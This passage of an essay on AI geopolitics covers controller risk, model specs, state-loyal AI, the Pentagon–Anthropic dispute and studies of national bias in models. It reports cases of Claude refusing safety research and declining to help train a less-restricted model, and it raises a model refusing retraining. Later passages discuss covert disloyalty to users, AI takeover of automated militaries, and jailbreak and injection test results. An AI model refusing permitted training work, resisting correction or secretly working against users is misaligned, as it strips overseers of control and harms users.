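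*q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × *t*

and raising *q* lowers it whenever *m* is smaller than *t*. With invented numbers, suppose *t* is 50% and better alignment research raises *q* from 50% to 90%. Under a controller with a 10% chance of misusing the AI catastrophically, total risk falls from 30% to 14%. Under one with a 40% chance, it falls only from 45% to 41%. Both improve, but the gap between them grows from 15 points to 27. People can therefore accept every premise, still want obedient AI, and care more than before about who controls it.

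Laws and institutions can change *m* much more than *t*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society has little influence on the result once a powerful AI sets out to disempower humanity suddenly, whereas misuse depends on who has access, what they want and who is watching them. Many political measures, such as slowing a race or requiring outsiders to assess an AI before its release, would probably reduce both risks. The effect of institutions on misuse is a reason to weigh a nation's institutions heavily when comparing controllers, and not to assume that they will stay the same during a race.

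### What developers tell their models to refuse

No leading developer aims for plain obedience. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises that nobody should ever use the company's models for purposes including genocide, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, and that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used". Mowshowitz compared that text with the October 2026 revision and found these red lines unchanged.

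Apart from the red lines and a few other firm rules, OpenAI's models remain close to obedient. The new text requires models to support attempts to oversee them, correct them or shut them down, to report signs that they are misaligned, and not to get around a prohibition by delegating the work. OpenAI treated the passages that told its models to love humanity as matters of style and cut them back. Mowshowitz thinks that was a mistake. The cuts do make the document read more like a set of limits on an obedient assistant and less like a description of someone good.

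Anthropic departs further from obedience. It describes *Claude's new constitution* (2026) as its vision of Claude's values and of the kind of entity Claude should be, and says the document directly shapes training. In passages that Patel and Greenblatt read aloud on the podcast, the constitution compares Claude to "a contractor who builds what their client wants" but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. When a client's wishes conflict with the well-being of society, Claude must try to do whatever is most beneficial. It should also trust Anthropic more than its customers. Greenblatt notes that the constitution specifically forbids power grabs, AI takeover and interference with Claude's training.

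If a ministry asked for a list of people to arrest, a plainly obedient AI would write it. An OpenAI model should refuse because the company has ruled out persecution, and Claude should refuse because it judges the harm unacceptable. The two approaches differ on orders that no list of prohibited uses anticipates. An OpenAI model would more often raise a concern and then help, while Claude has wider grounds for declining.

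Limits like these give the builder's nation some influence even over an AI that otherwise obeys. A Brazilian ministry can give orders to an American model, but the model will refuse some of them because of limits an American company set. If Chinese developers set and enforced the same limits, it would matter less whether the ministry used an American or a Chinese model. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them. A model may not behave as its developer intends, and Anthropic warns that Claude won't always live up to the constitution.

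### Whether an AI should serve its user or the public

Patel objects to Anthropic's approach because people will soon depend on AI to understand the world, manage their money and decide how to vote. He wants an AI that represents him the way a lawyer represents a client, even one the lawyer believes is guilty. Claude's constitution, as he reads it, "very explicitly" doesn't offer that. He would accept some guardrails, and suggests that if an AI did what its users wanted, the law should perhaps hold the users responsible for any crimes.

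Patel also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. He mentions a report that Amazon researchers asked Anthropic's Fable model to find the security holes in their own code in order to fix them. Someone planning a break-in would start with the same request about another person's code. A company that wanted to prevent every such misuse would have to keep its best models from the public, which would leave most people weaker than the few who had access.

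Greenblatt mostly agrees and would prefer AIs that faithfully represent their users. A power company doesn't decide what its customers do with electricity, and Greenblatt thinks there is something illegitimate about an AI company building a mind with its own idea of virtue and involving it in everyone's affairs. People disagree about what "good" and "virtue" mean, and Claude's understanding of them depends on training data the public can't see. Long-term aims of that sort might also encourage an AI to seek power to achieve better outcomes, if those aims took hold more deeply than the rules against seeking power.

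Greenblatt has heard of cases in which Claude turned down safety research it seemed to dislike and gave a poor excuse. In one test, it often refused to help train another model without the usual restrictions, although Anthropic has ordinary reasons to train such models. A refusal like this is clearly a fault in an AI whose job is to follow instructions, but if the AI is supposed to act on its conscience, developers may be unable to tell whether the refusal is a fault or intended behaviour. That uncertainty could be very dangerous if Anthropic asked Claude to retrain itself and Claude declined.

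Greenblatt also gives two arguments for the constitution. The first is that some people at Anthropic think it is easier to train a model to be good than to be a faithful representative. Greenblatt is sceptical of this and says nobody has tested it properly. The second is that an AI with a conscience might preserve some of the resistance that human staff can offer to a villainous order.

But Greenblatt doubts that it would do so where it mattered most. If a company's guardrails got in a government's way, the government would have them removed for its own use, and they would restrict only ordinary people. A state that can order a model retrained can remove the model's scruples as well as its refusals. The published limits would then do the least to narrow the difference between two nations in surveillance, repression and war, where that difference is likely to be largest.

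## AI that is loyal to a state

If a government strips the guardrails from an obedient AI, the AI will also obey anyone else who gets hold of it. A rebellious general or a clerk with a stolen password could turn it against the government. Rulers who worry about this would want a loyal AI, which would put their interests first no matter who was using it.

As long as the user and the state want the same thing, nobody can tell an obedient AI from a loyal one. Suppose a clerk in an interior ministry wants to send a journalist proof that the police have been faking crime figures. An obedient AI helps, unless its developer's rules forbid it. A loyal AI might refuse, which the clerk would notice. But it might agree and then leave the clerk's name in the files, or secretly inform the police. An AI that secretly works against its users is far more dangerous to them than one that openly refuses, and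 far harder to detect in a test.

### Constitution, government, party or leader

"The state" can mean several things, and an AI could be loyal to any of them. Suppose a president loses an election and orders the AI that runs the country's ministries to ignore the result and lock the winner out of every government system.

| The AI is loyal to | Its response to the order | What could change its response |
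|---|---|---|
| The constitution | It refuses, and gives the winner access on the day the law sets | A valid court ruling that the election was void |
| The government in office | It obeys, because the president is still in office | The winner taking office, which the AI is now helping to prevent |
| The ruling party | It obeys if the party backs the president | The party accepting defeat and dropping the president |
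| A single leader | It obeys | Only the leader |

An AI loyal to the government in office would serve one party after another through ordinary handovers, so for decades it could look like an AI loyal to the constitution. The difference would appear only when the people in office broke the constitution's rules for handing over power. Similarly, loyalty to a party and loyalty to its leader look the same until the party tries to replace the leader.

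Even loyalty to a constitution, which seems the safest option, depends on who interprets the constitution. If the AI defers to the courts, a president can change its behavior by filling them with allies. If the AI interprets the text itself, the developers who trained it have in effect chosen the country's final authority on what the constitution means.

American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, while China's army formally belongs to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). If each country copied its army's formal loyalty into its AI, the controller effect could be very large, since the American AI would protect elections that can remove the government and the Chinese AI would protect a party that allows no rival. But a leader in either country might prefer an AI loyal to him personally.

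### Soldiers who can refuse

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Carl Shulman bases his worry about AI security forces on how democracies survive. Majority rule is easier to maintain when most soldiers and police come from the same majority as the voters, because they are then less likely to shoot at protesters, and a government that people have turned against can fall. Shulman accepts that many unpopular governments have lasted with the backing of a well-treated minority. But that minority has to include the people with the guns, and the rulers have to keep them satisfied.

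AI could remove that need. Developers can already change a model's displayed behaviour very cheaply. Shulman mentions someone who noticed that GPT-4 tended to give progressive answers to political questionnaires and made a right-wing GPT with a little extra training on conservative material. Models trained only to be helpful will readily offer to help with bombs or murder. If setting an AI's real motives becomes as easy as setting its displayed behaviour, rulers could choose the loyalties of their soldiers, police, administrators and legal system.

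This could easily lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that those in power can maintain indefinitely. Dictatorships usually end because soldiers refuse orders, allies plot, the dictator dies or a foreign army invades. Loyal AI soldiers wouldn't refuse orders, loyal AI police could watch the dictator's allies, and an AI could keep carrying out the dictator's wishes after the dictator died. If AI also did most of the work, strikes would lose their power. Of these threats to the regime, only foreign invasion would remain nearly as serious as before.

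The loyalty would not have to be perfect to do great harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 2% chance of falling in any given year, and so about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If loyal AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, its chance of lasting a century would rise to about 90%. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about 37%, so a permanent regime would need the yearly risk to keep shrinking towards zero. People who discuss lock-in don't always distinguish a tyranny that lasts for centuries from one that never ends, although the difference hardly matters for anyone alive today.

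One objection is that the whole argument depends on Shulman's "if". A ruler who sees an AI army behave loyally doesn't know that it is loyal. Shulman himself describes a takeover in which a government orders its largely automated military to act and the military doesn't obey. A dictator who replaced human soldiers to prevent a coup might hand the country to AI systems that were only waiting for a chance to take over.

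If it is easy to make AI loyal to one ruler, it should also be easy to make it loyal to another. A plotter who once had to win over dozens of colonels might need only one engineer with access to the training system, who could switch the whole army's loyalty at once. Dictators would know this and guard the system obsessively. Even so, loyal AI might lock in dictatorship as a form of government while individual dictators could still be overthrown.

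The nuclear weapons that might stop a leading country from conquering others would also stop others from liberating it. This weakens the objection that foreign rivals could help a regime's opponents, as they have in past civil wars.

The most hopeful reply is that the same technology could protect a constitution. Human soldiers often obey illegal orders out of fear or habit, and an army of AIs that reliably refused such orders would be a stronger check on a president than any existing army. Shulman sees constraining a large AI population to protect a constitutional order as a new problem, and nobody has solved it. An AI could also enforce a constitution too rigidly. One that had enforced the American constitution of 1790 to the letter would have returned escaped slaves to their owners. An AI loyal to a constitution would have to leave room for people to amend it and to argue about what it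 means.

All of this applies to democracies too. An elected president with an army loyal to him personally could cancel the next election about as easily as a party secretary could avoid holding one. People who expect an American lead in AI to protect democracy assume that American AI would be loyal to the constitution, or at least not to whoever was president when it arrived.

### Chinese rules on what models say

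China has gone further than America in regulating the politics of AI models. Its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require any public-facing model to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026). The twelve official values include patriotism and harmony as well as democracy and freedom. The measures also ban content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

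Later rules turned these phrases into specific requirements. According to CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, companies must limit illegal or harmful material in training sources to 5%, keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, and register a service before launching it. By November 2025, 611 services had registered. A company therefore has to satisfy officials about its model's politics before it can sell to Chinese customers.

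The rules apply to services in China, but they also affect models that people run elsewhere. In a study that CEIAS cites, researchers ran DeepSeek's R1 on their own machines and found that it still censored its answers. The simplest way to censor a chatbot is to put a filter between the model and the user, but that filter isn't included when someone downloads the weights, so the developers had apparently trained the limits into the model itself.

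CAISI, which has since become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, measured the results in two rounds. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives. The share of answers that repeat them can still be low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports CAISI's finding that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

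In November, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points when asked in Chinese, roughly the same as the most censored DeepSeek model, but with only 7% in English. It was barely censored in Spanish or Arabic.

Other tests give much higher figures because they count refusals and deflections. The East Asia Forum article that IANS summarises reports that R1 refused or deflected roughly 85% of politically sensitive prompts. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and got balanced answers in only 17 to 41% of cases. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. A model can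 fail Aleph Alpha's test by saying nothing, whereas CAISI's score counts agreement with specific claims. CAISI's numbers are therefore a better measure of how often a Chinese model misleads people, and Aleph Alpha's of how often it is useless on Chinese politics.

It isn't clear whether newer Chinese models follow the state's line more closely. China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52% of the time, but R1, built on the same base, did so only 30% of the time. An updated R1 often gave short, evasive answers that read like statements from party representatives. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says ideological alignment deepens with each model. But Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of political questions to recent models from several countries and found R1, a 2025 model, more pro-China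 than the newer Chinese models he featured. Apart from DeepSeek's latest model, these newer models rarely refused to answer, though they often endorsed the official position. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and listed who had documented the violations.

The American government has published less about this since 2025, although its AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for CCP talking points and censorship. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro has no scores for either, and its July assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on the subject. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the CCP, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda.

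### What the American government demands

The United States has no general law on the political content of models, but the federal government sets conditions when it buys them. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, and the order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay for removing the model. NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of models during federal procurement.

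A company can ignore the order and sell to everyone except the government, but it must follow China's rules to serve the Chinese public. Still, an administration that decides what counts as neutral has some influence over models' output. A developer may find it cheaper to train one model that complies with the order than to maintain a separate version for the government.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what the Pentagon could use the company's models for. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the Pentagon at first had to follow the company's usage policy like any other customer, but in January 2026 it asked to drop the policy and use the models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the Pentagon wouldn't use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for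 weapons that kill with no human involved. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept the "all lawful purposes" wording.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on acceptable uses of Claude than their dispute suggests. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell says in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* that the Pentagon has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But it wouldn't let a supplier write those limits into a contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to compel it to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement quoted by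 Security Management that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

The Pentagon carried out the first threat, formally notifying Anthropic on 4 March that it had been designated a supply chain risk. Rosen (2026), who directs an Oxford programme on technology policy, called this unprecedented against an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal powers. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissented (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic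 PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Former military leaders, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google filed or joined briefs on Anthropic's side. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what the government can treat as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

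The Pentagon wanted a model that would obey. A model available for all lawful purposes would serve whichever officer was using it, and those terms would not make it turn against an officer who was plotting a coup. The word "lawful" does set a limit, but in practice the government's own lawyers interpret it first, and the courts may take months to rule otherwise. If a defeated president's lawyers called his order to lock out the winner lawful, a model supplied on those terms would probably carry it out.

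The case also shows how much an American company can resist its government. Anthropic refused to drop its limits, sued the military and won in one of two courts, though it lost the Pentagon's business. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same, because the party-state, according to CNAS, "does not tolerate independent power centers". But the resistance came from the company, and the Pentagon needs only one other supplier that accepts its terms.

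### Whether loyal speech means loyal conduct

China's rules make models repeat the party's views, but a model could do that and still help a dissident encrypt her messages. There is little evidence about how current Chinese models act, and most of it suggests that they have learned to repeat the party's views without becoming loyal to the state.

Chinese models follow the party line less closely for some audiences. Ozerov found that they gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and that they were generally less pro-China when told they were working for an American company. An AI loyal to the Chinese state would have little reason to favour Beijing less when working for an American company, unless it was hiding its loyalty. The models seem to match their answers to what the listener is likely to expect. American models show a weaker version of the same pattern. *‘Multi-part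 case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, though nobody supposes that those models are loyal to Beijing.

The lean also seemed to shrink when Ozerov put Chinese models into an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Refusals and endorsements of official positions typically became less common. This is encouraging, but Ozerov tested only answers to political questions, and an agent that answers frankly could still act disloyally towards its user.

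Commercial advice is closer to conduct. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two Chinese models and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 the same 60 questions about which software tools to use, across five coding projects. In English, Western tools made up about 96% of the first choices, and when Kimi K3 recommended a language model service, it most often picked its American competitor Claude. The answers changed when the questions were in Chinese. A model loyal to China would presumably have recommended Chinese suppliers to foreign customers, since they are the ones worth winning over.

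A loyal AI would also have to resist outsiders' attempts to control it, and DeepSeek's models were bad at this. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A government could hardly trust such a model to guard its secrets. GLM-5.2 has since done better, and none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it.

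Some findings point the other way. CEIAS cites CrowdStrike, a security company, which found that R1 produced insecure code about 19% of the time, and more often when the request mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing. A programmer working for a Tibetan group could get worse software and never know it. From the user's side this looks just like disloyalty, but it could happen without anyone intending it. Training a model to treat certain names as trouble might make all its work on them worse, and CrowdStrike's result doesn't show whether the effect was deliberate.

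Political limits trained into a Chinese model can also spread in ways that Beijing probably didn't order. The Jamestown Foundation describes a chatbot for Uganda that developers built by retraining Alibaba's Qwen-3 in a local language. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China, and it also softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Loyalty to the CCP would give Qwen little reason to do the latter. It may have learned something broader, such as that criticising governments is risky. If a model that had learned this helped to run a ministry, it could favour whichever government was in power.

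Such habits can be hard to remove. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reports in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to get rid of the party's "guidance" of public opinion. Ozerov found that, even in tasks unrelated to politics, some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. One such phrase does little harm, but a model that millions of people use to write reports and textbooks could shift what they take for granted without ever refusing a request.

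Researchers could test loyalty directly by giving an agent the same job many times and changing only whose interests it served. They could ask it to secure the computers of a power company in Texas, one in Sichuan and one in Taiwan, then compare how well it did and whether it told anyone. They would have to hide from the agent that this was a test, since Ozerov noticed models reasoning about the expected response when he forced them to answer yes or no. CrowdStrike ran a partial version of this test on one older model.

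Passing such a test today would be little evidence of how models would behave if they were trained after a government had decided it wanted loyalty. China already makes developers register their services and prove that the answers are acceptable, and officials could add requirements for how models behave to the same procedure. The Pentagon has shown that it will punish a supplier for keeping limits on how its models are used, but it has not asked for a model that would disobey the Pentagon's own officers to protect the president or the constitution.

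## Whether AI models hold the values of the country that made them

A model could fail every test of loyalty to Beijing and still have picked up Chinese views about family, authority or foreign policy during training. Such views would matter most in an AI that escapes, since nobody would be giving it orders.

Researchers have looked for national differences in how models answer surveys about right and wrong, how they judge countries and politicians, and how willing they are to help someone take power. The developer's country has some effect on how models judge countries and politicians, and very little on their survey answers. Nobody has yet detected an effect on which country's side the models help.

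### The claim that models reflect their creators

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. To gauge the models' opinions without asking for them, they showed each description to the model that had written it, in a new conversation, and asked how the writer probably felt about the person. This method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because people more often ask a chatbot who Edward Snowden is than whether it approves of him.

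Chinese models answering in Chinese differed sharply from American models answering in English. The American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Language explains part of that contrast, since models generally described pro-China figures more favourably in Chinese. But Chinese and Western models still differed when the researchers averaged over languages. The researchers also subtracted each group's average scores before comparing regions, so the results show where the groups differ most but give little evidence of how much they have in common.

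A model's values may also reflect the company that made it more than the country. Buyl and colleagues found that Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's favoured those associated with central planning. The researchers suggest that Baidu was building for the Chinese market and Alibaba for the world. They did not try to identify the causes of these differences, because most developers reveal too little about how they train their models.

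### Survey answers about right and wrong

If models simply reflected the values of the country that made them, Chinese models should answer moral questions more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, using ten Chinese and ten American models and two surveys that Chinese and American people had already taken. About 1,000 people had answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about matters such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. About 5,000 had answered the World Values Survey, from which the study used 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can ever be justified.

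The researchers gave each model each survey 20 times and averaged its answers. They then compared the pattern of those answers, **x**, with the pattern of each person's answers, **y**, using cosine similarity:

(**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| |**y**|)

The score is 1 when two respondents have the same priorities, 0 when their answers are unrelated and −1 when their priorities are opposite. The answers were first adjusted for any tendency to rate everything high or low, so the score compares what each respondent cares about most.

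All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values questions, the models' average similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than to Chinese respondents, and this gap was 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral foundations survey, the gap was about 0.18, and the developer's country made no detectable difference except for a small effect when the researchers also told some models that they were Chinese or American. Using the Chinese language, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the American lean only slightly.

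A few subjects accounted for much of the lean toward American answers. Chinese respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment as more justifiable. On all three, the answers from both countries' models were closer to the Americans' answers. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

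Several models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Baidu's Ernie, refused to answer some World Values questions, which left 15 models in the main comparison. The moral foundations survey is also a weak test of Chinese values, because Chinese participants' answers were, on average, slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese participants. Still, all 20 models leaned further towards the Americans than the Chinese participants did.

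The choice of questions matters more. The World Values Survey also includes questions about security and political regimes, but some of them have no Chinese answers, so Haslett and colleagues kept to ethical ones. Their result covers private morality well but provides little evidence about the politics that Chinese regulators care about most. For example, a model could hold Californian views on divorce and still repeat the Chinese Communist Party's account of Tiananmen.

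Other researchers found more sign of national culture. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared two Chinese and two American models in their "native" languages, using scales that social scientists use to compare national cultures. On average, each pair came close to its own country's values. But DeepSeek on its own did not match the values that the scales assign to China, and an average of two models can hide differences between them. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested models in six languages on twelve values rooted in Chinese culture. Preferences varied from model to model, and the same dilemma could get different answers in different languages. A model can therefore look more or less Chinese depending on the language of the test.

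### Judgements of countries

A person can share most of their neighbours' morals and still take their own country's side in every dispute. Bladon and Bent (2026) tested models for this kind of favouritism in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, using short accounts of clashes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft crosses a border, the other side shoots it down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The researchers inserted the names of real countries and swapped them to cancel any advantage from being named first. They asked models which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably, and based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually answered the two questions consistently.

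They report the results in log-odds. If a model picks China with probability *P* and the other country with probability 1 − *P*, its log-odds are

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

A score of zero means the model is evenly split. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, +3 means about 20 to 1, and a negative score means the odds favour the other country.

Bladon and Bent tested seven models, four of them from Chinese developers. They tested each one both as a base model, after pretraining only, and as a finished chat model, after post-training. The percentages below are average scores converted into the equivalent chance of picking China.

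| Model and developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) |

Post-training also moved all three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, away from China. In six of the seven cases, then, the model moved towards its maker's side, though for the Western models this means only that they became less favourable to China. Mistral's model favoured France when questioned in French but not in English.

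Six out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a split at least that lopsided would happen one time in eight if each model were equally likely to move either way. Only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China, and GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that the researchers suspect it had already received some post-training.

Even Qwen's preference depended on how the researchers asked. An instruction to be neutral cut it by roughly half. When models could write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it chose China's side about as often as the other side. Zhipu's GLM went from nearly neutral to −2.47, firmly against China. But Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland, so its preference wasn't based only on facts about real countries.

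The models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, compared with 238 billion in the DeepSeek model that Buyl and colleagues tested in 2024. Most were also well behind the current generation. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen, where Bladon and Bent expect Chinese models' preferences to be strongest. Bladon and Bent's results are good evidence that post-training can create a strong national preference, but they don't reliably show how strong such preferences are in today's best models.

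Larger models also react to the names of countries. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two mundane but useful policies from 0 to 100: a shared platform for customs paperwork and another for reporting cyberattacks. The text differed only in which country or bloc was said to support the policy.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
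| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |

The three American models scored a policy lower when China or Russia supported it. DeepSeek hardly did when asked for a score alone, but when Chupilkin also asked for a short justification, it gave the policies 74.8 with American support, 61.5 with Chinese support and 47.8 with Russian support. Its justifications mentioned concerns about trust and data sharing, much as the American models' did. The initial difference between DeepSeek and the American models might still be a national one, but the experiment used only two policies and ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter. It also can't show that the lower scores were unreasonable, because a supporter's reputation can affect whether a policy works.

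### Votes at the United Nations

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which models from the same four developers voted on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly passed without unanimous support between 1946 and 2025. Each model read the full text of a resolution and had to support it, oppose it or abstain, under instructions not to assume that it represented any country. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5%, Claude Sonnet 77.8% and DeepSeek 37.8%.

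To compare the models with governments, Chupilkin used a method from political science. Each country or model gets a position *θ* on a line, and each resolution gets a number *β* for how sharply it separates one end of the line from the other. An actor's inclination to support the resolution is then

*β* × *θ* + random noise

and a computer finds the positions that best fit all the votes. Agreeing about a resolution that nearly everyone supports therefore counts for less than agreeing about one that splits the Assembly.

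Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, Russia was closest to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini in this century, and France was closest to DeepSeek. The United States was furthest from all four models. But by a simple count of agreements, the three American models agreed most with China, and DeepSeek agreed with China least. No model votes most like its own country's government by either method.

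American models can agree with Moscow's votes on UN resolutions without preferring Moscow. The resolutions tend to combine contested details with aims that few people would reject. In 2020 the Assembly passed a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against, and all four models supported it. A government votes on the whole package with its allies, rivals and legal obligations in mind, while a model that judges the text on its merits may support it because its main aim is to feed people. Every resolution in the test had also passed, so a model that agrees with most official-sounding documents will match countries that usually vote with the majority.

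None of this explains why DeepSeek opposed 45% of the resolutions when China supported about 85%. Chupilkin collected one answer per resolution, in English, and repeated runs might have produced different positions. But if Chinese training had taught DeepSeek the Chinese government's view of world affairs, the effect should have been easy to see in more than 5,000 votes.

### Helping someone take power

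Giving opinions about UN resolutions is very different from helping one country gain power over another. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested behavior more directly by asking 24 models, 12 American and 12 Chinese, for practical help with shifting power. In some of the 576 requests, the user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense. In others, the user wanted to weaken someone without gaining anything, and in the rest, to take power from someone else. The requests ranged from rivalries at work to disputes between governments, and none involved openly illegal means. *PowerBench* also included 192 requests that models tend to refuse for other reasons, such as requests for very dark fiction.

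Models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power harmlessly, 14.5% of requests to weaken someone and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone. Refusals rose with the number of people who stood to lose, from 13.8% of power grabs against an individual to 41.3% of those against a whole society. All 24 models refused power grabs most often and harmless gains least often, so American and Chinese developers have apparently taught their models a similar rule of thumb.

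The researchers also assigned nationalities to the user and the target, then swapped them. A model that helped an American take power from a Chinese rival but refused when the roles were reversed would be favouring Americans. The models were slightly more willing to help a user from China or one of its allies weaken someone from America or one of its allies than the reverse. The odds of refusal were 17% lower in that direction, although refusal rates never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. When nobody stood to lose, the models slightly favoured American users.

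American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction. Martorell and colleagues had expected the bias to follow the developer's country, but they found no sign that it did. Chinese models seemed more reluctant to help shift power at all, with odds of refusal about 2.3 times those of American models, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Refusal rates varied much more between individual models, from 1% to 35% of the requests to shift power.

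With only 12 models from each country, the test could easily have missed a small difference. It also covered only the models' first replies, with reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show what a determined user might get after arguing for an hour. A model that helps a logistics manager outmanoeuvre a foreign colleague might behave quite differently if an army asked it to help plan an invasion.

### Why the tests disagree

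The subject of the questions explains much of the disagreement. National differences are clearest when the questions concern the politics of the developer's own country, such as Hong Kong's opposition. A Chinese company has to follow the state's censorship rules on such subjects, but it has little reason to spend money changing how its model answers questions about casual sex.

A model's judgments also depend on whether it can see which country it is judging. GPT-5 marks down a customs platform that China supports, yet votes for most of the UN resolutions that China supports. These results are compatible because a model can share American suspicion of China and still favor many of the resolutions China votes for, just as a person may agree with a proposal until they learn who suggested it.

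Some of the preferences may not be values in the sense that matters for an escaped AI. A value that guides an AI's conduct over months should persist when the AI is asked to explain itself. DeepSeek's even-handedness towards China and America did not, and much of Qwen's preference for China disappeared after a sentence or two of reasoning. The lean towards American views on private morality seems more stable, since it appeared in every model and changed little when researchers switched languages or gave models a new nationality. But nobody in that survey asked the models to reason first, so we don't know whether reasoning would weaken this lean too.

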